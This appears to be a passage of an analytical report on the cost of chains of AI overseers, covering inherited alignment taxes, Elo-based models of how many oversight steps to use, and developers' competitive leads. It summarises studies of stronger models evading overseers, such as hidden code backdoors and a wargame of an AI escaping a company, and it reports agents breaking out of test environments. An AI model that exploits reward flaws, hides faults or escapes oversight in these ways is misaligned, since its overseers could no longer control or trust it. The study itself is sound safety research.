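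A weakened model in such a loop affects the next one through its weights as well as the training it provides, so restarting from the original model might help. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested this over four rounds of reinforcement learning, with a larger reward model standing in for human raters. Restarting each round from the original model was robust, while models started from other points often failed to recover if an early round had trained them to exploit flaws in the reward model. However, restarting also discards useful progress, and with most methods the gains shrank after three rounds. The best results came from restarting but keeping the preference data from all earlier rounds, which removed the learned exploits and preserved what the model had learned from the raters' preferences. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*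 (2026) found that traits seldom grew over repeated fine-tuning. When they did grow in training on preferences, restarting from the initial model each cycle removed the effect.

A single benchmark score can hide some of the loss. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) trained agents over several rounds to protect the interests of the person they work for. For one model, the first round produced the fewest harmful failures and the second produced the fewest leaks of private information. Rounds three and four were worse, and the fifth had as few harmful failures as the first but the most leaks. No round in either model family improved on the previous one in every respect.

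None of these experiments isolates an inherited alignment tax. In the chess chain, the teachers differ in both size and training, and the repeated rounds mostly change the teacher and the student's starting point at the same time. Isolating the tax would require an experiment in which the overseers differ only in whether alignment has reduced their performance.

### Could the tax be negative?

If alignment training makes models more capable, the next generation could inherit a benefit. *The case for a negative alignment tax*, a forum post, points out that every leading laboratory adopted reinforcement learning from human feedback, probably because it made their models more useful. It also cites a 2022 Anthropic result in which alignment training improved the capabilities of large models but reduced those of models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters. If each of generations 1 to 5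 made its successor 5% cheaper to train and the savings compounded, generation 6 would cost 23% less than its baseline.

One commenter on the post objected that people who rate answers usually reward helpfulness and harmlessness together, and that rating only helpfulness would probably make a model even more capable. The same commenter noted that an agent that checks the ethical consequences of a plan takes slightly longer than one that checks only whether the plan will work. Another commenter pointed out that human feedback only stops models from doing things that people can recognise as bad.

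The case for a negative tax is even weaker for a chain of overseers, because the unaligned baseline already includes the benefits of ordinary human feedback. The additional oversight matters most for work that humans cannot judge, where customers may not notice its absence and so won't pay for it. The legibility tax also appeared in a model from the GPT-4 family, so size alone does not guarantee a negative tax.

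The tax could still be negative where amplified oversight provides a training signal that ordinary raters can't. Its sign may therefore differ between kinds of work, so a developer would have to measure it separately for each.

### Training two successors

A developer can test whether generation 2's losses burden generation 3 by training two copies of generation 3 from the same pretrained base. One copy's overseer has lost performance to the alignment tax, and the other's has not. Everything else should be the same, including the tasks, the amount of training and the number of judgements. Neither copy should train on known correct answers, which could hide the overseer's mistakes, so the developer keeps those answers for the final test.

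A suitable second overseer is harder to find. Generation 2 before its alignment training may also be less honest, which could itself change how its student turns out. A better choice is an aligned generation 2 whose lost abilities the developer has restored, for example by mixing in pretraining data. If no method fully restores them, the developer can weaken copies of the aligned overseer by known amounts, for instance by limiting their thinking time, and measure how much worse their students perform.

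The share of the loss that carries over is then

f = gap between the two successors / gap between the two overseers.

Small values of f are difficult to measure. If the overseers differ by 5 points and f is 0.2, the successors differ by only 1 point. Telling that difference apart from chance takes about 20,000 test questions per model when both get around half right, or fewer if the developer compares their answers question by question. Training runs also vary, so the developer should repeat the comparison several times.

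Testing early in the chain adds little to the total training cost. In the six-step example, generation 3 accounts for 9 of the 364 units of training cost. If the overseen stage takes half of that, a second copy adds just over 1% to the total, and running the whole comparison four times adds about 9%. But Anthropic's result for small and large models suggests that an early measurement may not hold for later generations, so the developer should repeat at least part of the test in a later generation.

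Two variations would help identify the cause of an inherited loss. The developer can give the weaker overseer extra inference compute and see whether the gap between the successors closes. If it does, extra compute at that step can make up for the loss, and the successor doesn't inherit it. To test for slower research, the developer can give each overseer the same number of hours to find a training recipe, then compare the resulting models. Without a time limit, the slower researcher might eventually find an equally good recipe, and the loss would appear only as a delay.

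Both successors should then oversee a generation of their own, because one link does not show whether an inherited loss fades. Suppose each generation loses L points through its own alignment training and also inherits a share f of its predecessor's total loss. After n steps the loss is

L × (1 + f + f² + … + fⁿ⁻¹).

With L = 2 points and six steps, the last generation loses 2.3 points if f is 0.125, 3.9 if f is 0.5, 12 if f is 1 and about 20 if f is 1.2. If f is below 1, the loss cannot exceed L/(1 − f), however long the chain is.

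## Choosing how many steps the chain should have

A developer could reach the capability of generation 6 in three longer steps or twelve shorter ones instead of six. Shorter steps keep each overseer close in ability to the model it judges, which should make oversight more reliable. Longer steps require fewer training runs, reduce delay, and give the chain fewer chances to fail.

### A model of nested oversight

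Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, calculated which number of steps is most likely to succeed. They treat each step as a game between an overseer and a stronger model that tries to get past it. Both players have Elo ratings, the measure used in chess, and the difference between the ratings predicts who wins:

overseer's chance of winning = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − overseer's rating)/400)).

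With equal ratings the chance is 50%. An overseer 400 points ahead wins ten games out of eleven.

A model's rating in a particular game can differ from its general ability. If faults are easier to find than to hide, an overseer may beat a model that is more capable overall. In the simplest version of the model, each extra point of general ability adds one point to a player's rating in the game. Let Δ be the gap in general ability between the first overseer and the final model. Let E be the overseer's edge, meaning its lead in rating over an opponent of equal general ability. If the developer divides the gap into n equal steps, each step succeeds with probability

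p = 1 / (1 + 10^((Δ/n − E)/400)).

Every step has to succeed, so if each of the n steps succeeds with probability p, the whole chain succeeds with probability pⁿ. The best n is the one that makes pⁿ largest.

Suppose the gap is 1,000 points and the edge is 800. With a single step, the overseer is 200 points behind and wins 24% of the time. With six steps, each overseer is 633 points ahead and wins 97.5% of the time, so the whole chain succeeds 86% of the time.

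| Number of steps | Success with no edge | Success with an edge of 400 points | Success with an edge of 800 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3% | 3% | 24% |
| 3 | 0.2% | 21% | 82% |
| 6 | 0.05% | 25% | 86% |
| 12 | 0.001% | 17% | 83% |

When the edge is very large, failures are rare, and the chance that any step fails is roughly

n × 10^((Δ/n − E)/400).

Adding a step increases the first factor and shrinks the second. The two effects balance at

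n = Δ × ln(10)/400,

or one step for every 174 points. For a gap of 1,000 points this gives 5.8, so six steps are best. The size of the edge has dropped out of the formula, so a developer in this situation doesn't need to know it precisely.

If the overseen model has the advantage at equal ability, one step is best, because each extra step adds another game that the overseer will probably lose. Even one step is likely to fail, though. With a gap of 1,000 points, it succeeds about once in 300 attempts when neither side has an advantage at equal ability.

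One step is also best if the overseer has reached the limit of its skill at the game. A more capable model would then be no better as an overseer, so there is no reason to train one for the purpose.

### Success rates in four oversight games

Engels and colleagues measured the ratings by having language models play four games against one another. They measured general ability with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers.

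The debates lasted three rounds, and the overseer judged them. In Mafia, a group of villagers tries to identify the player who is secretly eliminating them. In backdoor code, one model hides a fault in a program that must still pass its usual tests, and the overseer reviews the code. The wargame is a role-play in which an AI tries to escape from a fictional company while a monitor tries to stop it. A third model narrates and decides whether the AI escaped.

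| Game | Success at a gap of 400 points | How skill changes with general ability |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% | Judges improve, debaters do not |
| Mafia | 13.5% | Both sides improve, villagers faster |
| Backdoor code | 10.0% | Both sides improve, the model hiding the fault faster |
| Wargame | 9.4% | Monitors improve, escaping AIs hardly at all |

These rates already reflect the best number of steps for each game, and they generally fall as the gap widens. Where overseers improve faster than their opponents, the best number of steps increases with the gap. In backdoor code, two steps are best over a middle range of gaps, and one step is best at wider gaps.

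The much better figure for debate is hard to interpret because a judge who guessed at random would be right half the time. The result for backdoor code is also hard to interpret. Stronger models produced more working backdoors, but these were no harder to detect than the working backdoors from weaker models. Their faster improvement may therefore reflect programming skill more than deception, which would make the case for a single step weaker than it looks.

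The weakest and strongest models in the study were only 274 points apart, so even the 400-point results are extrapolations. The models tried to deceive only because they were instructed to. Engels and colleagues measured single steps and multiplied the results, but in a real chain one step could make failure at the next more or less likely. The games tested whether an overseer could catch or stop a stronger model. No model learned from its overseer, so the results don't show whether an overseer can train a stronger model to be trustworthy.

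### Training through intermediate model sizes

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) tested directly whether several short training steps work better than one long one, using models from the GPT-4 family. A small model labelled examples, and a larger model trained on the labels. The paper measured success by the share of the performance gap recovered, which is 0% if the larger model only matches the small one and 100% if it does as well as it would with correct labels.

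On chess puzzles, students recovered more than 40% of the gap when the supervisor was only slightly smaller, but almost nothing when it was one of the smallest models. The researchers therefore added two models of intermediate size between the supervisor and the student, making three training rounds instead of one. This recovered substantially more of the gap, especially for the largest students.

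The same chain brought only small improvements on standard language tasks and none for reward models. Shorter steps help only if the size of the step causes the loss. On language tasks, large students often recovered over half the gap in one step, and a wider gap did not reduce that share. Reward models usually recovered about 10% of the gap, and its size made little difference.

A better training method can also make extra steps unnecessary. On the language tasks, reinforcing students' own confident answers raised the median recovery for the widest gap from about 25% to nearly 80%. This took one step and no intermediate models.

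Two follow-ups from 2026 reached different conclusions. Uzunoğlu and colleagues compared their chess chain with direct training at its final size, 14 billion parameters, and at the intermediate sizes. With their filter for unreliable labels, the chain's lead grew from 1.5 percentage points at 4 billion parameters to 2.1 at 8 billion and 4.1 at 14 billion. Without the filter, the lead was 3.1, 0.5 and 1.0 points at the same sizes, so it did not grow along the chain.

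Bao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling properties of same-family on-policy distillation*, found no benefit. They used reinforcement learning to train a model with 0.5 billion parameters to solve mathematics problems, then transferred its skill to larger models. Each student model wrote its own answers, and the teacher model scored them word by word.

| Size of final student | Accuracy after direct training by the smallest model | Accuracy after training through intermediate sizes |
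|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 61.4% | 60.4% |
| 7 billion parameters | 72.7% | 70.0–71.3% |
| 14 billion parameters | 77.7% | 76.8% |

Longer chains ended with slightly lower scores than shorter ones, though Bao and colleagues ran each configuration only once. Every chain did worse than direct training. Reinforcement learning on the 14-billion-parameter model itself gave about 87%, so both the chains and direct training fell well short of what was achievable with correct answers.

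Models with higher scores were not always better teachers. The chain's 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 53.0%, compared with 39.8% for the original teacher, yet its 3-billion-parameter student did worse than the original teacher's. In another comparison, a partly trained 3-billion-parameter teacher scored 66.0% and its student reached 73.8%, while a fully trained teacher half its size scored 63.6% and its student reached 77.5%. A developer therefore can't choose the number of steps from the benchmark scores of possible overseers alone.

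Results on chains may differ partly because the training methods did. Bao and colleagues also had students first imitate answers from the smallest model, which reduced final accuracy by 6.6 points for the 3-billion-parameter student, 15.7 for the 7-billion one and 19.4 for the 14-billion one. A wide size gap seems to do much more damage when students copy a weak teacher's work than when the teacher comments on theirs. The two chess studies trained students on teachers' answers, which may be why intermediate sizes helped there.

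Training through all the intermediate sizes also took about 1.8 times as much compute as direct training in the mathematics study and twice as much in the chess chain of Uzunoğlu and colleagues, assuming the compute for each student is proportional to its number of parameters. The mathematics chain got slightly worse results than direct training. The chess chain improved results by 1 point without the filter and 4 points with it.

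### The cost of repeated attempts

Engels and colleagues choose the number of steps, n, only to maximise the chance of success, and their model leaves out the resources each step uses. We can include them by assuming that the developer repeats whatever fails. The total then depends on when the developer notices the failure.

Suppose each of six equally costly steps succeeds 90% of the time. If the developer notices every failure immediately, it repeats only the failed step. Each step then takes 1/0.9 attempts on average, so the whole chain costs 1.11 times as much as it would without failures. If the developer discovers failures only at the end and has to start again, a complete run succeeds with probability 0.9⁶, or 53%, and the average cost is 1/0.9⁶, or 1.88, times the cost without failures.

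In general, early detection multiplies the cost by 1/p, while late detection over n steps multiplies it by 1/pⁿ. With 12 steps, early detection still multiplies the cost by 1.11, but late detection multiplies it by 3.5. With 24 steps, late detection multiplies it by 12.5. The formula for late detection has the same form as the one for inherited overhead, with 1/p in place of k. Late detection therefore makes the cost multiply from step to step instead of adding up, even if no generation makes the next more expensive to train.

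The two multipliers stay the same if later generations are more expensive, but individual early mistakes become far more wasteful. In the six-step example, training generation 1 takes 1 of the 364 units. Repeating it immediately adds 1 unit, but if the developer discovers the problem only after generation 6, they have to repeat all 364. Knowing which generation failed hardly helps. If generation 4 was at fault, the developer can keep the first three but still has to spend 351 units again.

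*Cognitive Cells* (2026) recommends concentrating checks on the early stages for a similar reason. It deals with chains of calls to a small language model, each using the output of the previous call, rather than with generations of training. Errors accumulate in the same way in both. Regular checks can keep such a chain reliable at any length if each check makes fewer errors than have built up since the previous check.

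Checks cost money too, so it may not be worth checking after every step. Let c be the cost of a check as a fraction of the cost of a step, and suppose the developer checks after every m steps and repeats that stretch if it has failed. Relative to a chain with no failures and no checks, the cost is

(1 + c/m) / pᵐ.

The best spacing of checks depends on how much work a check takes. In this example, each step succeeds with probability p = 0.9, and a failed check means redoing every step since the last check. If a check takes half as much work as a step, the expected work per step, in units of one step's work, is 1.67 when checking after every step, 1.54 after every second step, and 2.04 only after the sixth. If a check takes a tenth as much work as a step, checking after every step takes the least work, at 1.22.

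These figures assume that checks never miss a failure. If each check caught only 80% of failures, a step that passed would be sound 97.8% of the time, and a six-step chain would have a 12% chance of containing at least one hidden failure, compared with 47% without checks. Repeating a failed step helps only if the next attempt can turn out differently. A flaw in the oversight method would probably cause the same failure again, and the developer would have to pay for a new method as well as another training run.

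### How a price changes the best number of steps

To see the effect of a price, suppose again that the gap is 1,000 Elo points and the overseer's edge is 800. Suppose also that the final model costs 729 times as much to train as generation 0, that the intermediate generations are separate models, and that the overhead factor is 2. The link between Elo points and training cost is assumed only for this example. Costs are in multiples of the cost of the final training run, and include the intermediate generations and repeated attempts.

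| Number of steps | Average cost if failures are noticed at once | Average cost if failures show only at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.3 | 8.3 |
| 2 | 2.4 | 2.9 |
| 3 | 2.4 | 2.7 |
| 6 | 3.1 | 3.5 |
| 12 | 4.8 | 5.7 |

A six-step chain is the most likely to succeed, but a three-step chain has the lowest cost in both columns. Going from three steps to six raises the chance that every step works at the first attempt only from 82% to 86%, while increasing the average cost by more than a quarter and adding three more delays. A single step has by far the highest cost because it fails so often.

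The developer might do better to spend the money for three extra steps on better overseers. Before counting repeats, a three-step chain with an overhead factor of 2.67 would cost no more than a six-step chain with a factor of 2. If the extra compute raised the overseers' edge by 44 points, three steps would be as likely to succeed as six. Nobody has measured how many points amplification adds in a real chain. A large improvement would matter far more than any choice of n, since another 400 points would reduce the six-step chain's chance of failure from 14% to under 2%.

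Average cost is a sensible guide only if a failed attempt does no lasting harm. Engels and colleagues warn that there may be just one chance to control or align the first superhuman systems. For a chain that ends with such a system, the developer should set a minimum chance of success before comparing costs. If the minimum is 85%, the cheapest chain in this example has five steps. If it is 90%, no number of steps is enough, and the developer needs better overseers.

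### A procedure for picking n under a budget

A developer can choose the number of steps as follows.

1. **Set the limits.** Decide on the final capability, the lowest acceptable chance of success, the budget and the latest acceptable date.
2. **Test single steps of different sizes.** Have existing models oversee others that are slightly, moderately and much stronger, on work with known answers and planted faults. For each gap, record how often oversight succeeds, the overhead factor and the delay. Train at least a few students as well, because an overseer that detects faults may still be a poor teacher.
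3. **Estimate the chance of success for each n.** Multiply the chances for the individual steps, using the measured rate for each gap. If failures at different steps are likely to have the same cause, treat the result as a rough guess.
4. **Calculate the cost and delay for each n.** Include the intermediate generations, the checks and the expected repeats.
5. **Discard every n that breaks a limit.** Choose the cheapest of those that remain. If none remain, improve the overseers or aim for a less capable final model.
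6. **Update the plan after every generation.** The remaining steps don't all have to be the same size, so the developer can shorten the next one if oversight is working less well than expected.

A longer chain takes more testing because each step has to be more reliable. For a 90% chance of overall success, each step has to succeed 96.5% of the time in a three-step chain and 98.3% of the time in a six-step chain. Showing this with 95% confidence takes about 85 tests without a failure for each step in the three-step chain, and about 170 for each step in the six-step chain. These results cover only the kinds of failure that the tests include.

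With a fixed budget, the best number of steps can differ from the number with the lowest average cost. Suppose the developer in the example notices failures only at the end and can spend exactly three times the cost of the final training run. One attempt costs 2.2 times as much as that run with three steps and just under 3.0 times as much with six. The budget covers only one attempt in either case, so six steps are better because they succeed 86% of the time instead of 82%.

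With a budget of 4.5, the developer could make two attempts at the three-step chain but only one at the six-step chain. If the two attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 97%. The shorter chain is then the better choice, provided the developer can recognise a failed final model before it does harm.

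## Comparing the whole chain with unaligned training

To judge an accumulated tax, a developer also has to know how close its rivals are and whether the final model has to compete with theirs at all. A chain that costs three times as much as its baseline may be affordable for a developer with a year's lead but ruinous for one whose nearest rival is two weeks behind.

### Cost, performance and date

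In *Three kinds of competitiveness*, Kokotajlo (2020) distinguishes three ways an aligned system can compete with other systems. It is cost-competitive if it costs no more to build and run, performance-competitive if it does the relevant tasks about as well, and date-competitive if developers can finish it sooner than the others or not much later.

How much delay, cost and performance each matter depends on the kind of competition. If an AI system reaches a point where it improves so fast that its owner gains a decisive advantage, timing matters most, and a project whose system is twice as capable and half the price still loses if it needs 100 days longer. If AI agents instead take over the economy gradually, over decades, cost and performance decide which designs spread, and a delay hardly matters. In a long political struggle between powerful factions, the quality of AI advisers matters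 more than their price.

Kokotajlo rates iterated amplification as decently date-competitive but weaker on cost and performance. It would therefore do best in the first kind of competition, where it only has to reach the point of rapid improvement and the leading project could probably attract enough investment to cover the extra cost. Kokotajlo calls this a quick opinion, and a chain of six steps may be less date-competitive than the rating suggests. If each step adds three weeks, the chain takes 126 days longer than ordinary training, which is more than the 100-day delay that loses the race in the example.

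*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) distinguishes training competitiveness from performance competitiveness. A proposal is training competitive if a team with a reasonable lead could use the training method without losing that lead. It is performance competitive if the finished system could do the jobs people want advanced AI for. In a chain of overseers, the extra compute, labor and delay of all six steps affect training competitiveness. An inherited performance tax, or a tree of calls that the developer never distilled, affects performance competitiveness.

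Hubinger expects amplification by imitation to be training-competitive for work that is mainly thinking, such as making decisions, but not for fine motor control. Even for thinking work, it could fail to be competitive if almost nothing passes the overseer's safety check. The finished system's performance depends on whether people can always split a hard task into easier ones. It will fall short on any task that requires an insight no group of people could reproduce by dividing up the work.

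Recursive reward modelling has the advantage that people only need to judge the work, not demonstrate it. But it has to train one general model on a collection of poorly defined tasks. The finished system might outperform an amplified one, because it can come up with ideas no human would have and learn strategies whose benefits appear only in the long run. Hubinger considers both abilities potentially dangerous. If the models in the chain have different objectives for the final result, they might also compete for control over it, which would make the system less useful and less safe.

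### How large a slowdown is tolerable

Neither author says how large an alignment tax would be too large. In a 2018 exchange with Christiano about amplification, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, listed the conditions under which the scheme would be of practical interest. One was a slowdown more like 20-to-1 than 1,000,000-to-1.

The millionfold figure came from an idea the two had discussed for getting faithful imitations of people from untrusted AIs. A developer would train a million different predictors, look for cases where they disagree, and check those cases against real people to expose the dishonest predictors. Christiano thought there were ways to reduce the penalty, but agreed that a millionfold slowdown was unacceptable and considered even a tenfold one "almost totally doomed".

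The two limits are only a factor of two apart, but they seem to rest on different assumptions about rivals. Yudkowsky was asking how far ahead of all other projects one team could be. That team would use its system for a single decisive act before another project's unaligned AI caused a catastrophe, so the system would not have to compete in a market for years. A team with a big lead might tolerate a factor of 20. A factor of a million would require governments to hold back every other project through worldwide surveillance, which Yudkowsky did not expect them to do well.

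Christiano gave no reason for the stricter limit in the exchange. But his stated goal for the scheme, an overhead that falls to zero as AI becomes more complex, fits a world in which aligned systems must compete with unaligned ones indefinitely and without government help. In that world, a system that cost ten times as much as its competitors would soon have hardly any users.

Both figures are personal judgements that predate today's language models. Opinions at the time also differed widely on how much overhead the scheme would add. One participant in a related forum discussion gave a 30% chance that building a generally capable AI with a narrow version of amplification would take at most ten times as long as building one without safety restrictions, and a 60% chance that it would take at most 100 times as long.

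Leike would tolerate a tenfold or even hundredfold tax on a model that does alignment research, because it has no customers to lose and developers have good reason to share its results. For products, he is about as strict as Christiano in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, because customers can switch easily and even a small tax could drive many of them away. OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2, for example, launched with more safeguards than Stable Diffusion and Midjourney had, and both competitors became more widely used, although they differed in other ways too.

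The argument depends on the taxed work being a small part of development. In Leike's calculation, a 1,000% tax raises the cost of that work from 1% of development to 11%. A 10,000% tax would raise it to 101%, about as much as development itself. If the work started at 10% of development, a 1,000% tax would be enough to raise it to 110%.

Christiano and Leike can therefore both be right. A tenfold slowdown of everything a system does makes it ten times as expensive, but a tenfold tax on 1% of development adds only about 10% to the total development cost. In the six-step chain, only generation 6 has to meet the stricter standard, and only if the developer wants to sell it.

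### A required tax that rises and falls

In these limits, the tax is a single number. The researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt instead treats it as a function of capability. At each level of capability, the tax is the total investment in safety that would keep the risk acceptable, divided by the total investment in capability. At a safety tax of 10%, developers spend one dollar on safety for every ten on capability.

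The shape of the function depends on the problem. Error-correcting codes solved the problem of noisy signals, and using them has added little overhead since. Computer security needs continual work because every new system brings new weaknesses. Most technologies have problems of both kinds. Cotton-Barratt expects the required tax to start low, because a weak technology can do little harm, and to settle at a constant level once there is nothing important left to discover. In between, the tax will usually peak, because developers have to fund the safety research as well as apply its results.

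Cotton-Barratt guesses that the height of the peak matters most for whether developers can coordinate to pay the tax, followed by how suddenly the peak arrives, how long it lasts and where the tax finally settles. A peak of 0.1% should be fairly easy to manage, but if safety required a thousand times the investment in capability, the world would need very serious coordination. Cotton-Barratt thinks the peak for AI will probably come when systems are mildly to moderately superintelligent, which would be late in a chain that reaches that level.

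A peak in overhead adds more to the total cost when it comes late. Suppose the overhead factor in the six-step example is 1.2 at most steps but rises to 4 at the peak. If the peak affects only generation 4, the chain costs 1.4 times as much as the same six models without oversight. The multiple rises to 2.0 if the peak covers generations 4 and 5, and to 3.1 if it affects only generation 6. The average also doesn't show how hard the peak would be to get through. With a factor of 4, three quarters of the spending on that generation goes on oversight, and a rival close behind could overtake at that point.

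Automation could move the peak in either direction. AI that does alignment research makes safety easier to achieve, and it might help safety more than capabilities if capabilities research runs short of compute first. But if AI speeds up capabilities while oversight is still limited by the speed of human judgement, developers will need to hold back more of their capability work to stay safe. Developers have some influence over this because they can use each new generation of AI for oversight before using it to build the next.

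Risk also declines gradually as spending on safety rises, so each level of risk requires a different tax. For a well-understood problem, these taxes are close together. Nobody knows how hard it is to align advanced AI, so the tax for a 1% risk of disaster could be many times the tax for a 10% risk. A developer that calls its chain affordable should say what level of risk it is assuming.

### Reserving costly oversight for the riskiest tasks

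One proposal is to accept a high alignment tax on only a few tasks. A company's AI agents mostly do routine work such as writing emails and fixing small bugs, and only a tiny fraction of what they do could lead to catastrophe. If the company uses agents that cost 100 times as much for 0.1% of the work, its total costs rise by about 10%. It can identify the most dangerous tasks in advance, or design its processes so that few tasks are dangerous, just as companies give only a few trusted employees direct access to the bank account.

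This works for a finished model in everyday use but is less suitable for training the next generation, which the proposal lists among the tasks that are critical to get right. If a tenth of training had an overhead factor of 100, the total cost would be almost 11 times as high.

The part of training that needs oversight has also grown. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* cites an estimate that post-training used about 5% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute in early 2024 and pretraining used 67%. For late 2026, the projection was 55% for post-training and 7% for pretraining. Post-training's share of the two together would therefore rise from 7% to 89%. If oversight doubles the compute that post-training uses, the overhead factor for training as a whole is 1.07 with the early 2024 shares and 1.89 with the late 2026 shares. The estimates cover the companies' total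 compute, so they are only a rough guide to any single model.

A developer could still be selective within training, for instance by sending 1% of the model's attempts to a judge that costs 100 times as much as the usual one. This would roughly double the cost of judging, whereas sending every attempt would multiply it by 100. But a mistake in training spreads. If an agent does something harmful while answering an email, the harm may end there, but a bad habit that a model learns from harmless-looking examples can show up later in dangerous work. Somebody also has to recognise which examples belong in the 1%, and they may not be able to do so on work that people can't judge.

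Selection is more promising for the work around training. Generation 5 might write training code for generation 6, change its reward or recommend that the developer trust it as the next overseer. These decisions are limited in number, so even very resource-intensive checks on them would add little to the total.

Concentrating oversight on the early generations, which take less compute, would also keep the total alignment tax down, but the most capable generation probably needs careful oversight the most.

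### Leads between developers in late 2026

The leading American companies are very close. In November 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 passed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on an index of benchmarks by the testing company Artificial Analysis. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* said the frontier had changed hands "again". A lead that changes hands this often probably amounts to weeks rather than months.

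The American lead over China is longer. According to the research group Epoch AI, Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by an average of 7 months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. These figures are based on public release dates. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds about two months, because American companies often wait longer to release their best models.

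The gap differs on other measures. In October, Bloomberg Intelligence put it at a record low of 3% on the LiveBench benchmark, according to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported that by late November the best Chinese model scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis index and the best American model scored 65. It added that the gap might grow to nine months.

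The choice of test explains some of the disagreement. *How far behind are open models?* compares the best closed models with models that anyone can download, the best of which are mostly Chinese. It found a gap of 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks but 8 to 10 months on private ones. A developer that counts on a lead should therefore measure it on tests its rivals have not seen, and on the abilities it cares about.

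Chinese developers learn a great deal from American models, for instance by training on their answers. ChinaTalk cites an estimate by the think tank IFP that the leading American companies have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, which should give them a lead of about 13 months. Copying appears to reduce that lead by about half. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* that what matters is how large the gap would be if American companies slowed down.

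The American lead over Chinese developers might shrink by less than the length of the slowdown. If all the American companies hold back their new models for six months, Chinese developers have to wait six months longer for new material to copy. This helps only if the companies slow down together. If one developer delays its models to oversee them, rivals everywhere can still learn from the others.

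### A break-even test for the six-step chain

To compare a chain's alignment tax with these leads, a developer has to convert the tax into months. IFP's estimate gives a rough conversion rate. If 16 times the compute equals 13 months, each doubling equals 3.25 months. This corresponds to effective compute growing about 13-fold a year, between the 4-fold and 16-fold growth in the earlier examples.

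Suppose that developer and rival have equal budgets from now on. Let F be the cost of the whole chain divided by the cost of its baseline, n the number of steps, and d the delay per step in months. The chain then sets the developer back by

13 × log(F)/log(16) + n × d months.

It breaks even if this equals the developer's lead at the start. The three cases below all have six steps.

| Case | Assumptions | Overhead factor of the chain | Months lost to cost | Months lost to delay | Total |
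|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Oversight adds a quarter to training costs, the developer would have trained the intermediate models anyway, and each step takes 60 hours longer | 1.25 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Middle | Oversight doubles the cost of each step, the intermediate models are extra, and each step takes three weeks longer | 3 | 5.2 | 4.1 | 9.3 |
| High | As in the middle case, but half of the overhead carries over to later generations and each step takes three months longer | 19.5 | 13.9 | 18.0 | 31.9 |

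In the low case, a developer at the American frontier would stay well ahead of China but could fall behind its closest American rivals. The delay in the middle case is longer than the seven-month average lead and about as long as the nine-month lead that ChinaTalk's adjustment suggests. It would fit within the 13- or 14-month lead that American companies might have if nobody could copy them. The delay in the high case is far longer than any current lead.

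At the same conversion rate, Christiano's tenfold slowdown is equivalent to losing about 11 months and Yudkowsky's 20-fold slowdown to losing about 14, not counting any delay. Christiano's limit is therefore longer than the present lead over China, and Yudkowsky's is roughly what the lead would be without copying.

The middle case is close enough to the limit that modest improvements could change the result. With delays of three weeks per step, the chain uses up a seven-month lead at an overhead factor of about 1.8, a nine-month lead at 2.8, and a 13.5-month lead at about 7. If the developer would have trained and sold the intermediate models anyway, the factor falls from 3 to 2 and the total loss falls from 9.3 months to 7.4. Also shortening each delay to one week reduces the loss to 4.6 months.

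Delay becomes more important as progress speeds up. Suppose all developers progress twice as fast, the pace METR estimates for Anthropic on well-specified tasks. A doubling of compute is then worth about 1.6 months, so the compute penalty in the middle case comes to 2.6 months instead of 5.2. But a seven-month lead also shrinks to 3.5 months, while the delays still take 4.1. The delays alone would use up the lead, unless the AI that sped up development also sped up oversight.

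The test also assumes that the developer has no advantage in research speed after the start. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates that a leading American company has about 3.5 times as much compute as a Chinese counterpart, and that this might make its research 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. The American company would then need less than 13 months to match two years of its rival's progress. If the chain took two years, the company would have 11 months for oversight on top of its initial lead, which is enough for the middle case. But Chinese developers have kept up so far with less compute, so the company could count on those 11 months only if it stopped them from copying its work.

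A chain can pass this test and still produce a model that is too expensive to compete with an unaligned one. If generation 6 has to answer every question twice to match an unaligned model, each answer costs twice as much, however early the model arrives. The developer therefore has to compare running costs separately, or include the performance tax in F if it plans to make up for the lost performance with a larger model.

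### What rivals have to pay anyway

The comparison so far assumes that the rival does no safety work and has no setbacks, but real developers do have setbacks. Parrack reports that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release delayed OpenAI by weeks to months in 2026, after its agents had broken out of test environments and into other organisations' systems. If similar problems delayed a rival by two months, the overseen chain could lose nine months instead of seven and still match the rival. This extra allowance applies only if the chain's oversight would prevent such incidents.

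Developers with no interest in alignment also have to pay for graders, and they may have to build amplified ones as models take on tasks that ordinary raters can't judge. That would shrink the chain's alignment tax, but the tax might still be large, because a commercial grader has to recognise work that customers will like, while an overseer in the chain also has to detect a model that is hiding something.

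Developers can avoid some of these costs by copying another developer's model. A rival that trains on the answers of a generation 6 model gets part of that model's ability without paying to train or oversee generations 1 to 5. The more easily others can copy the final model, the less of the chain's cost its developer can recover.

Agreements or laws could impose the alignment tax on every developer. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposes that AI companies slow the growth of their models' capabilities so that safety work can keep up. He committed Anthropic, which he heads, to giving outside evaluators permanent access much like that of employees. Common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress would require the participation of other companies, in some cases with government support, and eventually of other countries. If all American companies had to run similar chains,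 their lead over China would matter more than the few weeks between them.

Amodei thinks even one or two extra years before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if companies used that time for alignment. One year would cover the middle case, but the high case would need more than two and a half years.

### Whether companies would pay

A chain with a low alignment tax is useful only if a company decides to build it. Critics of plans to automate alignment research doubt that companies will. AI companies already employ many capable human researchers, and most of them work on capabilities. One critic expects companies to use human-level AI mostly for capabilities too. The leading company would still have a competitor a few months behind it, and would again say that it couldn't spare the resources for alignment.

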